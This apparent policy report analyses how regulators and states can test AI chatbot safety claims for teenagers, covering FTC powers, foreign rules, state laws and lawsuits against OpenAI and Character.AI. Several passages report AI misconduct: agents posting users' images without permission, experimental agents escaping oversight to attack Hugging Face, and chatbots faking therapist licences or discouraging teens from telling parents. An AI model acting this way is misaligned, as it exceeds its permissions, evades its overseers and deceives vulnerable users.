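The developer advertised Larkspur as "safe for teenagers, even in difficult moments", which parents could reasonably take to mean that their child can rely on it during a suicidal crisis. The developer had no reasonable basis for that claim when it first ran the advertisement. Clinicians found no serious failures in 1,000 crisis conversations, but the developer produced these from only 50 scenarios. After a correction for this repetition, the test rules out only failure rates above about 2% in similar conversations, and we consider 0.01% the highest acceptable rate. The developer also did not test how Larkspur responds to teenagers who only hint at suicide or who talk to it for months. In everyday use, about 2.5% of conversations break the developer's own rules for teenagers. The developer has not shown how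 many of these are dangerous or studied what happens to teenagers who use Larkspur, so even "safe for teenagers" on its own is unsupported. We have not found that Larkspur is dangerous, and the developer may describe what it tested and found, including the limits of those tests.

The developer could replace the slogan with any of these three statements.

| Honest rewrite | Why the evidence supports it |
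|---|---|
| "We tested Larkspur on 50 simulated conversations with suicidal teenagers, 20 times each. It gave no dangerous replies and always pointed to a crisis line. It could still fail your child, and it may miss hints." | It reports the crisis test accurately and includes the number of scenarios. "1,000 conversations" alone would suggest 1,000 different crises. |
| "In our tests, about one everyday conversation in 40 broke our rules for teenagers. Ask your child what Larkspur tells them." | One in 40 is the 2.5% rate after correcting for the grader's mistakes. |
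| "Larkspur is for homework and everyday questions. We have not shown that it is safe to rely on in a crisis." | It makes no promise about safety and tells parents what evidence is missing. |

The developer should print all three sentences of the first rewrite in the same type size. The second rewrite would be the most useful to a parent choosing between products, but a developer is unlikely to publish its failure rate while its rivals keep theirs private. The developer would probably choose the third, which drops the claim about difficult moments but needs no further testing.

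## Obtaining the evidence: who can demand it and what they can order

Unlike the Larkspur reviewer, who had the developer's test results from the start, outsiders usually have only the advertisement and the product. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. The test suggests that alerts sometimes fail, but four accounts are too few to show how often. The test also can't show what evidence OpenAI had when it advertised "notifications to keep teens safe". That information is in the company's records, which parents generally have no right to see unless they sue. A consumer-protection agency can demand the records before accusing the company of anything.

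### What the FTC can demand

The FTC's main tool is the civil investigative demand, a written order to provide evidence about a possible violation. A subpoena can obtain existing documents and testimony, while a civil investigative demand can also require written answers to questions (FTC, 2025). News reports often call both subpoenas. If nobody at a company recorded which version of an assistant it tested, a request for documents would produce no record of it, but the company would still have to answer a written question about it.

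A company that objects can ask the FTC's commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If they refuse and the company still does not comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Most investigations are confidential, so parents will rarely know that the agency has doubts about a product.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to file written reports, even for a study with no specific enforcement purpose. In September 2025, the FTC (2025) used this power to ask seven companies how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI.

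The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to send a sworn report. It calls the products "AI companions" but defines the term broadly enough to include a general assistant that gives educational advice. A reviewer of a safety claim would ask several of the same questions.

| What the order asks for | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| Statements to users, app stores and rating bodies about safety tools and the intended audience, with the targeting criteria for each advertisement | What the company claimed, and whom it was trying to reach |
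| Tests of each version before release, the thresholds it had to meet, and who approved it | Whether the company had evidence for that version, and whether the version met the company's own standard |
| Safeguards the company considered but rejected, and why | Whether it knew of a weakness and a way to reduce it |
| Complaints by month, topic and age group, and concerns raised by employees | When the company learned that its earlier evidence might be unreliable |
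| Research on harm or on how long people use the product, including outside studies the company has accessed | Whether it ignored unfavourable results |
| How many users in each age group turned on optional safety settings | Whether an advertised protection reaches many children |

The order also requires recipients to report the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of daily minutes spent with the product in each age group. If the 5% of teenagers who use a chatbot most talk to it for three hours a day, a test made up of 20-message conversations is weak evidence of how it affects them.

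The order does not require new tests or set a pass mark. A company that never tested its product on simulated teenagers can truthfully say so. That answer would be of little use to a researcher studying harm, but it could be strong evidence that a safety claim lacked a reasonable basis.

As of early December 2026, more than a year after it sent the orders, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. When it publishes them, it will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so parents may still not learn how a particular chatbot performed. The FTC can share confidential information with other enforcement agencies, subject to limits.

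Delay can also make evidence harder to obtain. According to Brinsa, Character.AI is in bankruptcy proceedings, and a bidder has offered $10 million for assets that include the app and records of users' conversations. A buyer might have little reason to keep old test results, and the staff who understood them may have left. An agency that suspects a claim is unsupported should therefore ask the company early to preserve its records.

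### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises reports that the investigation began in the summer and concerns unfair or deceptive practices. The agency also planned to request information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Outside evaluators may hold drafts and unfavourable results that a developer never published, as the university testers did in the Evolv case.

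Two weeks later, on 14 October, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. Curi (2026), citing one unnamed source in *Scoop*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency.

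The investigation followed incidents in which AI systems acted without permission. *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on other websites at least 53 times. None of these reports says that the FTC has asked for the evidence for claims about teenagers. But an agency that obtains both a company's marketing and its records on safeguards can compare them, and may find an unsupported claim it was not looking for.

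### Penalties and refunds

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive advertisement. One exception applies if the company knew that the FTC had already found the same practice unlawful in a case against someone else. To establish that knowledge, the agency sends companies a "notice of penalty offenses" that summarises its earlier decisions. In April 2023, it sent notices about substantiating advertising claims to some 670 companies that sold medicines, supplements and similar products (FTC, 2023).

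The notice lists several unlawful practices, including making safety claims without competent and reliable scientific evidence and misrepresenting how much proof supports a claim. The FTC said the notice applies to any marketer who makes claims about a product's performance, so the agency could send the same notice to AI developers. In support, the FTC cites decisions including POM Wonderful and two 1998 cases about car braking devices. It cannot cite Workado or IntelliVision, because consent orders do not count for this purpose.

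A commentary in Natural Products Insider argues that these mass notices have a weak legal basis because only one court decision had interpreted the provision. An AI developer could add that it could not learn from a ruling on pomegranate juice which tests a chatbot needs. This objection is strongest if the developer ran reasonable tests and experts disagree about whether they were enough. It is much weaker if the developer tested nothing, because the notice makes plain that objective claims need evidence.

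The eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* sets the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. The amount did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had left the inflation data incomplete, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 100 separate advertisements, the maximum would be about $5.3 million, which a large developer could easily afford. If it counted 100,000 subscriptions sold to parents who had seen the claim, the maximum would be about $5.3 billion, though a court could impose far less.

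Refunds are also difficult to obtain. For decades the FTC went directly to federal court for orders requiring companies to return their customers' money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Section 13(b), the provision the agency had used, allows only injunctions. The ruling reversed a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021).

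To recover money for a first violation, the FTC now usually has to win an administrative case, wait for the order to become final, and then bring a second case in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". A developer that honestly relied on an inadequate test might avoid paying anything. Refunds would also do little for families who used a free chatbot.

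The FTC can still seek money when a company violates an existing order, a formal FTC rule or certain other laws, such as the children's online privacy law. It can also negotiate payments in settlements. The agency could write a rule about AI safety claims, which would let it seek penalties for first violations. To do so, it would first need reason to believe that the problem was widespread, and it would have to offer hearings with limited cross-examination.

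### Countries where the seller must produce proof

In a US substantiation case, the FTC has to prove that the seller's evidence was inadequate. Other countries place more of the burden on the seller. Under Article 12 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts or agencies must have the power to require a trader to provide evidence for a factual claim when appropriate in the circumstances. If the trader provides too little evidence or none, the court or agency may treat the claim as inaccurate.

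Article 12 does not require the trader to have had the evidence when it made the claim. A developer might therefore be able to defend a claim with tests it ran only after a complaint, although national rules could be stricter than the directive. It could not do this in the United States. The directive is better suited to stopping false claims than to making companies test before they advertise.

The British advertising code, like the US rule, requires marketers to have evidence before they make a claim, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) can treat a claim as misleading if the marketer had none. The code covers companies' own websites and social media posts as well as paid advertisements. The ASA cannot impose fines, but it publishes its rulings, asks platforms to remove advertisements, and can refer persistent offenders to government enforcers.

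*The Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008* also allowed British courts to require evidence for factual claims when an enforcer sought an order. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced those regulations in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide whether a company has broken consumer law without going to court first, and can fine it up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover, including for a first violation.

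Canada's Competition Act prohibits claims about a product's performance or efficacy unless they are based on an "adequate and proper test", and the company has to prove that it ran one. The telecoms company Rogers advertised that its Chatr phone service had fewer dropped calls than new competitors. In 2013 an Ontario court found that the claim was not false or misleading, but that Rogers had not tested it properly in some cities before advertising there. Rogers later had to pay a C$500,000 penalty. A Canadian regulator could use the same argument against a developer that tested its chatbot only in English and then advertised its safety to French-speaking families.

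Australia's consumer law gives regulators a faster way to see the evidence. They can send a "substantiation notice" that gives a company 21 days to provide information or documents that could support a claim. The company must answer the notice but does not have to prove the claim, and weak evidence is not in itself a violation. If the regulator then goes to court, it generally has to show that the claim was false or misleading.

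| Rule | Must the seller have evidence before advertising? | What can happen if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| US substantiation rule | Yes | The FTC can prohibit the claim, but usually cannot impose a penalty for a first violation |
| Article 12 of the EU directive | The article does not say so | A court or agency can treat the claim as inaccurate |
| British advertising code | Yes | The ASA can rule against the advertisement, but cannot fine the company |
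| Canadian testing rule | Yes | The company can face a penalty even if the claim is true |
| Australian substantiation notice | No | The regulator learns that the claim may be unsupported, but still has to prove that it misleads |

The Canadian rule is probably the most demanding for the claim "safe for teenagers" because the company has to prove that its test was adequate. A company could argue that safety is not "performance" or "efficacy", but that would be hard to argue about a claim that a chatbot detects self-harm and alerts parents, since those are things the product does.

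### Industry self-regulation in the United States

The American advertising industry also reviews claims itself, mainly through the National Advertising Division. A competitor can challenge an advertisement there without filing a lawsuit, and the division expects the advertiser to provide its evidence. Participation is voluntary, but if a company refuses to take part or ignores a decision, the division can refer the matter to the FTC.

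This could work well for comparative claims. If one developer advertised "industry-leading" protections for teenagers, a rival would have the expertise and motive to question its tests. But a rival may hesitate to challenge a vague safety claim if it makes similar ones. Decisions also usually omit confidential data, so the public sees the reviewers' reasoning but not the full evidence.

A related body, the Children's Advertising Review Unit, monitors advertising to children under 13. In May 2024 it warned companies that its guidelines apply to AI, including advertising that could mislead children about what is real or make them think they have a relationship with a brand's character. One of its early AI cases, about the children's art generator KidGeni, dealt mainly with privacy. Neither the warning nor that case established how much testing a company needs before it calls a chatbot safe.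 Most of the unit's work also excludes teenagers, the group AI developers now advertise to most openly.

### State laws that create evidence

Advertising law applies only once a company makes a claim, but some state laws require AI companies to produce safety information whether or not they advertise. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026 and warned that differing state rules could burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose favours transparency and parental controls over bans and age verification.

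California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. A general assistant with memory and a friendly manner could fall within that definition. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish the procedure on their websites. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break.

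From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A reviewer could use these reports to check whether a company's referral system works at all, but not to find out how many people at risk it missed. SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Advertising a companion as "safe for teenagers" would therefore conflict with the company's own legally required notice.

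Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that people can sue under SB 243 without waiting for a regulator. Someone injured by a violation can seek the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. In such a lawsuit, the plaintiff could ask for the company's internal records on how it designed and tested its crisis procedure.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A chatbot that encouraged 100 teenagers to harm themselves in 100 separate conversations would probably fall outside that definition.

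SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for large developers. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects developers more than the FTC's rule, under which good faith alone is no defence to making a claim without a reasonable basis.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has gone further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. These audits may not examine how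 an assistant talks to a suicidal teenager, but they could create a profession of auditors with access to developers' records, and regulators could later use those auditors to check claims about vulnerable users.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots is much closer to the subject. It covers products that use generative AI to hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier says they can help with mental health conditions or a reasonable person would believe so. Suppliers must disclose that the chatbot is not human and may not sell users' health information. Suppliers that file a safety policy with the state and follow it have a legal defence in some cases.

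To qualify for the defence, a supplier must involve licensed therapists in developing the chatbot and must test it before release and regularly afterwards. The tests must aim to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. Few companies could meet this standard by testing replies alone, but it gives the reviewer a specific alternative to compare the risk against, which the word "safe" does not.

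| Law | People it mainly protects | Risk it addresses | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots, especially known minors | Suicide, self-harm and sexual content | Published crisis procedures and, from 2027, annual counts of referrals |
| California SB 53 | The general public | Catastrophic incidents | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
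| New York RAISE Act | The general public | Severe risks from the most advanced models | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | The general public | Severe risks from the most advanced models | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Utah HB 452 | Users of mental health chatbots | Harmful therapy-like conversations and misuse of health data | A filed safety policy and test records, if the supplier wants the legal defence |

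### Choosing a remedy

When an agency finds a safety claim unsupported, the simplest remedy is to stop the company from repeating it, but parents who saw the claim may go on believing it. The FTC faced this problem with Listerine, a mouthwash that Warner-Lambert had advertised for decades as preventing colds. In 1977 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order requiring the company to state in its next $10 million or so of advertising that Listerine would not help prevent colds or sore throats.

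An AI developer can contact its users directly to correct a claim. An order could require it to send every parent with a linked account a message such as "We advertised this assistant as safe in a crisis. We did not have enough evidence to say that." Teenagers would need their own message inside the app, since many have no linked parent. A corrected web page alone would miss most of the people who relied on the original claim.

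An order can also require testing before the company makes the claim again. It should specify what the tests must cover, because an order that required only "competent and reliable evidence" would leave the parties to argue about the same questions after the next advertisement. But it should not fix every method for twenty years, because the products and the tests will change. For Larkspur, the order could require the developer to test the current version with many different crisis scenarios, including indirect hints and long conversations, and to have clinicians check the grading.

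An outside audit makes most sense when the company has hidden or misreported results. The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies let the company choose between an auditor and a disclosure. An order for a chatbot used by vulnerable people could remove that choice and require the auditor to send its report to the regulator before the company sees it. Otherwise the company could press for changes to the report, as the FTC alleged Evolv did. The auditor would also need access to transcripts and failed runs, with safeguards for users' privacy.

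A ban on serving minors is hard to justify without separate evidence of serious harm of the kind the authorities alleged against NGL. It could also backfire, because a fifteen-year-old who loses access to the teen version may lie about her age and use the adult one, which has fewer protections. A narrower order could stop the company from advertising to teenagers until it has better evidence, or require it to turn off a feature for them, such as romantic role-play.

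Penalties can make an unsupported claim cost more than the tests would have. In the United States, penalties become a serious threat mainly after the first order, because the FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each later violation. A company that expects only a warning for its first unsupported claim may advertise now and test later. The British and Canadian penalties for first violations reduce that incentive if regulators impose them.

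## Bringing a case: the lawsuits over chatbot safety claims

Between June and November 2026, at least eleven American states and one Canadian province sued OpenAI. Most of the states accuse the company of harming children or people in distress and of misleading the public about the danger. The accusations below come from the complaints, which give only the plaintiffs' side, and are not court findings.

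A state can challenge a safety claim in several ways, often within the same complaint. If the assistant Larkspur were real, a state could allege that the claim "safe for teenagers" was false, that the developer hid a known risk, or that the developer lacked evidence for the claim. It could also allege that the product's design was unfair to its users, regardless of the advertising.

| Charge | What the state has to show | Evidence most likely to decide it |
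|---|---|---|
| False statement | The claim was untrue as reasonable people understood it | Tests of the product, injuries and expert testimony |
| Hidden risk | The company left out a danger that would have mattered to users | Complaints, staff warnings and internal research |
| Unsubstantiated claim | The company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim | The company's test results on that date |
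| Unfair design | The product causes substantial injury that users cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh | Injuries, proof of what caused them, and safer designs the company could have used |

Unfair design and unsubstantiated safety claims are separate charges that require different evidence. A teenager's death may be strong evidence of an unfair design, but it is weak evidence of which tests the company had run when it advertised. If the company had no tests on file, that could prove its claim was unsubstantiated, even without evidence that the product had hurt anyone.

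### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Attorney General's complaint names several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of its ten counts rely on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance.

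The complaint opens with the slogan "Built with safety in mind", according to the Florida Phoenix, a news site. The fraud count relies on two other statements, the LinkedIn message that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and OpenAI's description of safety as central to its mission. Florida alleges that ChatGPT is not safe for teenagers because it can lead to self-harm, cognitive decline and addiction. The state cites the death of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide.

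Florida also relies on outside research, some of which fits the claim poorly. In one survey it cites, 13% of teenagers who used AI chatbots had been exposed to suicidal messages, but Florida does not say in its complaint how many of them used ChatGPT. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT itself, posing as teenagers. They reported that it typically gave a brief warning and then detailed advice on drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. That test dates from August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls, so OpenAI can argue that the researchers tested an earlier version of the product.

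These weaknesses matter less if a court reads "helps keep teens safe by default" as a promise to every family, because a few serious failures could disprove it. If the court reads it as saying only that some protections are on by default, Florida would have to show that those protections do not exist or do very little. OpenAI would prefer this reading, and the word "helps" gives it some support.

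Part of the dispute is about who receives the protections. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", but OpenAI had announced in January that it would estimate users' ages and give likely minors extra safeguards. Age estimation is a kind of gatekeeping, though it doesn't verify age. The court will need to know which accounts the system covered in June and how many teenagers it missed.

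In its complaint, Florida also says that OpenAI failed to warn users that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. The state adds that parents receive alerts only if they link their account to their child's, and then only in "limited situations". A company can mislead people by not disclosing a danger they would want to know about, so this part of the case doesn't depend on any slogan.

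OpenAI responded to the suit by describing its safety work. In Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, a spokesperson acknowledged that this work could not undo a child's death and said that the company was "committed to getting this right". Florida is also conducting a separate criminal investigation. Prosecutors opened it after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

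### The hurried testing of GPT-4o

The part of the complaint closest to the substantiation rule is about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Florida alleges that when OpenAI learned Google was about to release a new model, it moved its own launch to the day before. According to the complaint, OpenAI then spent one week on an evaluation that needed months, and Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. An employee told reporters that the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

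If true, this is damaging, but a short test may still be adequate. A week is enough for many automated tests, but not for studying months of use or having clinicians retest the product after each fix. A court would need to know what OpenAI tested as well as how long the testing took.

The hurried tests may also have covered the wrong risks. Florida says OpenAI's preparedness team later called the process "squeezed", but that team evaluates catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons. Even a thorough review of those risks would not have supported a claim that ChatGPT was safe for a suicidal fifteen-year-old.

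The dates are also a problem. The post about keeping teenagers safe was online in June 2026, two years after GPT-4o's launch. By then, according to the complaint, OpenAI had released the GPT-5 family, including GPT-5.5 in April. A hurried test in 2024 doesn't show that OpenAI lacked evidence for a claim about the 2026 product. The test is more relevant to what OpenAI told the public about safety in 2024, when people Florida says were harmed were using GPT-4o.

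Florida cites inadequate testing in several of its ten counts but does not quite accuse OpenAI of making an unsubstantiated claim. It lists selling a product "without adequate safety testing" as an unfair practice and calls the failure to test adequately negligent. It also alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. This last allegation comes closest, but it concerns a false statement rather than an unsubstantiated one, and Florida does not identify the statement in that count.

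Florida could probably add a charge that the safety claims were unsubstantiated. Its law requires courts to give "great weight" to the FTC's interpretations of the federal ban on deceptive practices, and the FTC has treated unsubstantiated claims as deceptive for decades. The complaint disclaims any federal cause of action, but a Florida court could still use the FTC's reasoning to interpret state law.

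To prove ordinary deception, Florida must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. It does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. To obtain civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, it must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

Fraud is harder to prove. Florida courts generally require that the speaker knew the statement was false and intended someone to act on it, and that a person who did so was injured. The complaint alleges only that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, and "should have known" describes carelessness more than fraud. Altman is a defendant on the trade-practices counts but not on the fraud count. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* notes that the state's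 trade-practices law can apply to officers who directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices.

### The eight suits of October 2026

On 12 June, less than two weeks after Florida sued, a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI, according to The Innovation Attorney. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. News and Sentinel's *West Virginia joins seven states suing OpenAI over alleged risks to children* (2026) reports that West Virginia filed in Mason County Circuit Court.

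Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that the states filed separately instead of bringing one large case so that each could use its own consumer law. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, also wanted Nebraska parents on the jury. Separate cases give the states several chances to win, but OpenAI can cite any favourable ruling in the other cases. Courts may reach different conclusions about the same slogan, because the laws and the evidence differ.

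The accusations about advertising are broadly similar. *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026) summarises them as a charge that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, reliable and appropriate for teenagers. West Virginia alleges that the company misled people into believing that ChatGPT "puts safety first" (Schulz, 2026, *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws*). The Arizona Attorney General makes the charge in the title of an announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The states also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings and to OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research.

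"Puts safety first" is vague enough that OpenAI could call it puffery. The computing pledge and the age ratings are more specific. Florida alleges in its complaint, citing an article in the *New Yorker*, that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power and provided 1% to 2%. But the pledge was for research on controlling future AI systems, so breaking it would reveal little about how ChatGPT treats a child today.

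The suits also attack ChatGPT's design. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the states' argument that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. According to Levy, Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Such a design could be unfair even if OpenAI had never advertised to families. It could also make a safety claim more misleading, because a parent who trusts the claim may watch less closely.

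Iowa wants much more than corrected advertising. *美 8개 주, 오픈AI에 소송⋯"챗GPT 안전성 과장"* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites Reuters, lists civil penalties of up to $40,000 per violation, the return of unlawful profits and the deletion of users' data. Iowa also wants OpenAI to stop further tests of its advanced models until an independent body has verified their safety. That demand may be related to the "cyberhacking agents" in the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Stopping the tests would do little to correct what parents believe about ChatGPT, and the independent body would itself have to test the models.

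In its reply, OpenAI described its "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and conceded that "no system can be perfect". The company told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

These figures help OpenAI against a charge that ChatGPT harms most teenagers, but the states' strongest examples involve a small number of people in distress. A girl who uses ChatGPT for chemistry in the afternoon and talks to it about suicide at night would still be among the nine in ten. A few teenagers could also use it for hours without raising the average much. Saying that perfection is impossible doesn't answer a state that asks what tests supported a safety claim.

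### Two state laws that require a reasonable basis

Two of the eight states already have a version of the substantiation rule in their consumer laws. Kansas prohibits a supplier from claiming that a product has particular "uses, benefits or characteristics" unless the supplier has a reasonable basis for the claim and relied on it. If the supplier claims that a benefit has been proved, a separate provision requires it to have the kind and amount of proof it claims, which is the same rule the FTC applies to establishment claims.

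Iowa's law treats an advertisement about a product's performance, uses or benefits as deceptive if the seller had no reasonable basis for it at the time. Unlike the FTC's rule, Iowa's law also puts the burden on the seller to show that it had one. OpenAI might therefore have to defend its evidence for a claim about protecting teenagers in Iowa even if the state could not prove the claim false.

Press coverage of Iowa's suit focuses on false assurances, missing warnings and the lack of mandatory age checks. Those accusations are easier to explain to a jury than a lack of testing, and they support larger demands. But the reasonable-basis provision could help Iowa if the evidence about harm is mixed, because the state could argue that OpenAI should not have advertised a safety benefit before resolving the uncertainty.

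Both laws leave room for argument about whether they cover free accounts. Kansas's law covers transactions "for value", so OpenAI might say that a teenager who pays nothing has not entered into one. Florida has anticipated a similar objection by alleging that users provide valuable data in exchange for the service. A court's decision on this argument could matter a great deal, since many teenagers use the free version.

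### Later suits against OpenAI

Oregon sued OpenAI in November over alleged child safety problems (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). British Columbia had sued in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. Under the Canadian province's consumer protection law, a supplier accused of a deceptive practice has to prove that it did not commit one, which is unusually favourable to plaintiffs. A claim under that law could require OpenAI to produce evidence to clear itself, much like Iowa's rule.

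California's suit, filed on 16 November, challenges what OpenAI said about its testing, though it does not concern vulnerable users. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state says OpenAI missed or ignored signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

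A company's claim about how it tests its product is easier to check than a claim that the product is safe. A regulator should be able to learn from logs and staff records who was monitoring the agents and when. It could check the claim "rigorously tested with teen safety experts" similarly, by asking who the experts were, what they tested and what they recommended. It could prove such a claim false without showing that the assistant had ever given a teenager a dangerous answer.

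### Character.AI and chatbots that claim to be therapists

Some Character.AI characters present themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors, a kind of claim that is central to the cases over the service but rarely appears in the suits against OpenAI. A teenager may receive a reassuring claim about the product from the chatbot itself, during a private conversation, in wording that no marketing department has approved.

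In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a tool for creating chatbots, for allegedly marketing themselves deceptively as mental health tools. Paxton's office said chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals and invented qualifications. The investigation let Texas demand documents before deciding whether to sue, but it was not a finding that either company had broken the law.

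The state can disprove a chatbot's claim that "I am a licensed psychologist" without a clinical trial, because no software holds a psychologist's licence. But "Talking to me will ease your depression" might be true, so the state would have to examine the evidence for it. The two claims often appear together, and the false claim to a licence can make the promise of treatment more persuasive.

Character.AI could argue in its defence that users create many of the characters, which raises the question of who is legally responsible for what those characters say. It could also argue that the service warns users that the characters are not real people, but the warning does little if a character then contradicts it, particularly when the user is thirteen or in crisis.

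Kentucky went further than Texas and sued Character.AI in January 2026 over its alleged safety assurances to parents and minors. These assurances concern the whole service, so Kentucky does not have to rely only on what individual characters said. It will need to show how parents understood the assurances and that the service did not live up to them. Character.AI's records of complaints and of how long minors talked to particular characters would be useful evidence on whether the assurances were false and whether the company hid any risks.

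Character.AI's bankruptcy has complicated these efforts. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general, including Kentucky's, filed a notice in the proceedings on 14 October. They say an investigation by several states identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations. The states began investigating after a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a child who had used the service.

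Bankruptcy usually pauses lawsuits against a company, but governments can generally continue suits that enforce consumer protection laws. They can collect a money judgment only through the bankruptcy process, so a large penalty against a company with few assets may produce little money. An order controlling what happens to the product can matter more.

Character.AI has voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. The attorneys general object that these limits are incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them. A buyer could also keep the old safety claims while removing the protections they depended on. The states have reserved the right to challenge any sale, which gives them a chance to ask for binding limits before a sale goes through. They also want protection for users' private conversations, including children's.

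### Complaints from advocacy groups

Private groups cannot sue to enforce the FTC Act, but they can ask the agency to investigate. In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint with the FTC about Replika, a companion chatbot. They accused its maker of targeting vulnerable people and encouraging emotional dependence. They also alleged that the company made unsubstantiated health claims, misrepresented scientific research and used invented testimonials in its advertising.

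The charge about health claims applies the substantiation rule directly. The FTC could ask Replika's maker for every study it had when it ran the advertisements, and would not have to prove that Replika had made anyone lonelier. But the groups could not demand to see the company's files, so they could not be sure that it lacked evidence.

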